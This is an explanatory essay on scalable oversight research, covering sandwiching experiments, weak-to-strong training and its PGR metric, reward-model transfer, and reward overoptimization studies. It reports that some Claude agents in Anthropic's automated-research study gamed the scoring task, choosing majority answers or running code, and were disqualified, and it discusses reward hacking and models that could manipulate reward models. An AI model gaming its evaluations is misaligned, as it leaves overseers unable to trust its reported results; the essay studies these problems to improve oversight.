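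The whole improvement could have come about without participants catching any of the model's mistakes. Suppose they knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. Alone, they would have been right on 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57%, which matches their actual score. The model was also right on 57% of questions when simply asked. If participants had accepted its answer whenever they didn't know, and it was equally accurate on those questions, they would have been right on 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75.5%. Their actual score with the model was 75.4%.

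The transcripts fit this explanation. Conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 turns, while those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6. Participants were most accurate when they didn't consult the model at all. But people probably talk longer about harder questions, so this doesn't prove the conversations were useless.

On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern. Participants had not read the stories, so they knew few answers themselves, and deference can't easily explain why they beat the model. Some checked the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and looking that up in the story. The difference between checking and deferring matters more as models improve, because once a model can answer every question its supervisors can, supervisors who defer to it on the rest add nothing.

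### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing only that it was usually right, and gave a new probability. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a third probability. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

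GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total and did no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Confidence in a particular wrong answer can reasonably rise when a search turns up no contradiction, but anyone who weighs evidence correctly will, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. Suppose someone thinks each answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes one in five of the wrong answers while never contradicting a right one. Confidence should fall to zero for the exposed answers and rise to 79% for the others. Average confidence in the wrong answers then falls from 75% to 63%.

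Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they had accepted GPT-4's answer because they found nothing against it. The participants' research helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. GPT-4's research questions were a weak aid, as domain experts who reviewed those written for its wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

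The participants were not experts, and other methods of oversight may work better. But any such method should beat the baseline this experiment identifies, which is accepting whatever the model answers. The experiment is another reason to hide an imitator's answers from the experts who audit the imitator.

### Weak-to-strong training

Sandwiching experiments need many hours of human work. Weak-to-strong training replaces the people with a small model, the teacher, which labels examples for a larger model, the student. Researchers know the correct labels but don't show them to the student. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score serves as a ceiling. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

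PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

The student imitates the teacher, which stands in for the expert, so a student with perfect fidelity would have a PGR of 0. To score higher, the student has to disagree with the teacher mostly where the teacher is wrong. This can happen if some of the teacher's mistakes are random, as with Goldberg's clinicians, or if the student already has the necessary knowledge from earlier training and the labels mainly indicate what kind of judgment to make.

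In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do this. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat tasks, and their best PGR was 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days (800 combined hours of work), at a cost of about $18,000.

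The agents could submit each idea to a server that returned its PGR. Every score revealed a little about the hidden answers, so the 0.97 has the same weakness as the best result from many backtests. Anthropic therefore tried the two best methods on new tasks. The best scored a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. When Anthropic used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

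Some agents also found the answers without learning anything from the teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and had the student choose it. Another was supposed to predict whether code was correct, but ran the code instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts. They would have earned high scores, but neither trick would help with a research proposal that nobody can run.

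Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, that automating this kind of research is already practical. Anthropic adds in its summary that the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which most AI safety problems lack.

### Reward models on other people's preferences

A student can also do well on cases like its training data and badly elsewhere. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using six datasets of preferences between pairs of answers. Three datasets covered helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three covered harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

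They trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of one dataset's real labels. The teacher then labeled the other half, and a larger reward model learned from those labels. Finally they tested both models on new pairs from the same dataset, the source, and on the other two datasets of the same kind. They did this with both Llama and Qwen models, and reported three measures in percentage points:

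- *Raw gain* is the student's accuracy on the source minus the teacher's.
- *Out-of-distribution gain* is the student's accuracy on another dataset minus the teacher's accuracy there.
- *Net transfer* is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the source compared with the teacher.

Le and colleagues compared plain training on the teacher's labels with three refinements. The first encourages the student to make confident predictions, so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In the second, SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose a label. The third, their own method ANCHOR, penalizes the student if its internal representations move far from where they were before training.

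| Student | Source | Raw gain | Other dataset | Gain there | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | HelpSteer3 | +1.71 | Anthropic Helpful | +1.46 | +1.46 |
| Llama, confidence | Anthropic Harmless | +3.26 | RAIL | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Qwen, confidence | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.23 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Qwen, ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.61 | −2.61 |
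| Llama, SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | Anthropic Helpful | +9.95 | −5.72 |

In the middle three rows, which are not typical, the student beat its teacher on the source but did worse than the teacher on other datasets. With plain training, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets, tied one and lost one by 0.04 points. Its average gain was 2.4 points on other datasets, compared with 1.2 on the source.

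But a student can beat its teacher and still do little better than guessing. In the first row, the student was right on 76% of pairs from HelpSteer3 but only 54% of those from Anthropic Helpful, where its teacher was right on 53% and guessing would be right on 50%.

Comparing the students with the ceiling, a strong model trained on real labels, is more informative. On the source dataset, plain students were on average 1.0 point behind the ceiling. On other datasets, they were 6.4 points behind a strong model trained on those datasets' real labels. About 5.2 of those points would have remained if the students had learned from the source's real labels, so most of the shortfall came from the change of dataset and only about 1.2 points came from the weak teacher. ANCHOR reduced the teacher's part to 0.2 points but had little effect on the rest.

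The datasets differ in length and in who labeled them. Prompts in HelpSteer3 are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and the preferred answers are about seven times as long. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, while Anthropic Helpful's come from people. Each accuracy measures agreement with whoever labeled that dataset, so some of the shortfall may reflect different preferences rather than mistakes.

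### A recovery of 1,537.5%

The Qwen student in the third row of the table had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its source. The teacher was right on 87.97% of the test pairs, the ceiling was 88.05%, and the student was right on 89.20%, so

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375.

The gap between the teacher and the ceiling was 0.08 points, equivalent to one pair in a test set of 1,222. The standard deviation between training runs was much larger, at 0.48 points for the teacher and 0.42 for the ceiling. If the ceiling had scored 0.16 points lower, the same student would have had a PGR of −1,537.5%.

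A Llama student trained with the same method on the same dataset gained 5.08 points, four times as much, but had a PGR of only 151%. A very large PGR therefore usually means that the teacher was already about as good as the ceiling, which leaves the experiment nothing to measure. Reporting all three accuracies makes this obvious. Le and colleagues warn about the problem and provide a full table of the accuracies.

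### How optimization creates unlabeled cases

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the cases before the imitator judged them. A developer who uses a reward model to train another model has a harder problem, because training makes the second model's answers less and less like those that people compared. The share of target cases unlike any labeled case, *s* in the overlap bound, therefore grows, even if there was no distribution shift at the start.

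Measuring the damage with people would take many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of the human. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

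They optimized answers for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

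For best-of-*n* sampling, a simple formula fits the average gold score:

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy, and *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*) measures how far the chosen answers are from the original model's usual ones. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Because *d* grows slowly with *n*, if the gold score peaked at the best of 32 answers, the whole gain would not be lost until the best of about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar formula with *β* log *d* in place of *βd*.

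Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that the proxy scores two points above average would then be, on average, one point above average by the gold score. Choosing answers with ever higher proxy scores would keep raising the expected gold score, though only by half as much as the proxy score.

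The fall requires errors that grow as the answers become less familiar. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the labeled pairs, the proxy may learn that length is always good, and optimization will then lengthen answers past the point where extra words help. The developers could not discover this from held-out pairs, because the original model produced those too.

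Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The experiment's main limitation is that it measures only how closely a proxy matches the gold model. Real human raters sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right, and optimization can exploit that too, but a proxy that copied such raters perfectly would still pass this test.

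### What researchers have measured since

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits this method, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that optimization could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest proxy. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, while growth in direct proportion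 to the number of comparisons explained only 57%.

Aouad and colleagues' theory compares optimization to picking the best item from a list. If the quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. Comparisons help by ranking more answers, so each additional comparison helps less than the one before. The theory implies that developers with ten times as many comparisons should optimize only slightly further. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong, but they have not yet tested it with human preferences.

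Other studies found overoptimization in newer kinds of training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 held-out questions and from wrong to right on only four, so its accuracy fell by 43 points. This result is about validity because accuracy was scored against known answers. The model's answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

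Optimizing against a proxy doesn't always make the true score fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the answer it scores highest does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the kind of answer that optimization finds, which its average error on labeled cases doesn't show.

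### Fresh labels during training

Developers can return to the experts as the answers change. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on two tasks without answer keys. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research. A stronger Claude model served as the expert, and a copy of the model being trained served as the proxy.

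When the models trained against the original proxy, the expert's scores soon began to fall. Compared with the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, this training achieved only 8% as much for Qwen and 39% as much for Haiku, even at the best stopping point. Ye and Benton then collected the expert's written comments on the latest outputs every few hundred steps and retrained the proxy on them. With the retrained proxy, Haiku matched direct training using a tenth as many expert judgments. Qwen achieved about 80% of the improvement from direct training with as little as a twentieth as many judgments, and all of it with a third as many.

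Written comments were essential, because a proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores went wrong again within 200 steps of every update. Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between the proxy's scores and the expert's, which fell as training went on. The expert's scores sometimes dropped even when the correlation was positive.

This amounts to a series of spot checks on a population that keeps changing. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which is more convenient to work with than a person. The method also requires an expert who can judge the new answers, so it helps when labels are hard to obtain but not when nobody can supply them.

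### From known answers to unknown ones

Tasks with known answers are unrepresentative because someone must already have settled the answers, which favors exam questions, short programs and clear comparisons. Bowman and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect practiced the task. The student model in a weak-to-strong experiment may likewise have been trained on similar problems, with solutions, before the teacher labeled anything. It would have less of this help on a problem nobody has solved.

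The supervisors' mistakes may differ too. A small model's errors may be partly random and so easy for a student to ignore. People judging work beyond their understanding may make consistent errors, which a capable model can learn to predict and repeat, as the human simulator does. A high PGR with a small model as teacher doesn't rule this out. A tougher experiment would use labels from people who had been fooled in the same way.

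Researchers also use scores to improve their methods, but they won't have scores when the answers are unknown. Bowman and colleagues want methods that work on the first attempt, without feedback from experts. The fairest test is therefore to settle on a method, apply it to a new task and score it once. Anthropic's trials on math, code and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this, with mixed results.

In an experiment that withholds known answers, each task counts as one observation, however many questions it contains. If a method works on all ten of ten randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26%. The random sample also cannot include tasks whose answers are unknown.

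Failures are easier to generalize than successes. If people can't catch a model's mistakes on questions with published answers, they will probably do no better on harder ones, unless they have more skill or time than Recchia's participants did. To generalize from a success, we have to assume that the unsolved tasks resemble the solved ones in whatever made the method work.

Researchers can test part of this assumption by varying the difficulty of the tasks and the strength of the models, as Recchia and colleagues recommend. If a method works less well as tasks get harder or models get stronger, it is unlikely to work beyond the range tested. Consistent success is more encouraging, but the method could still fail outside that range. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they tested were too weak to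 do.
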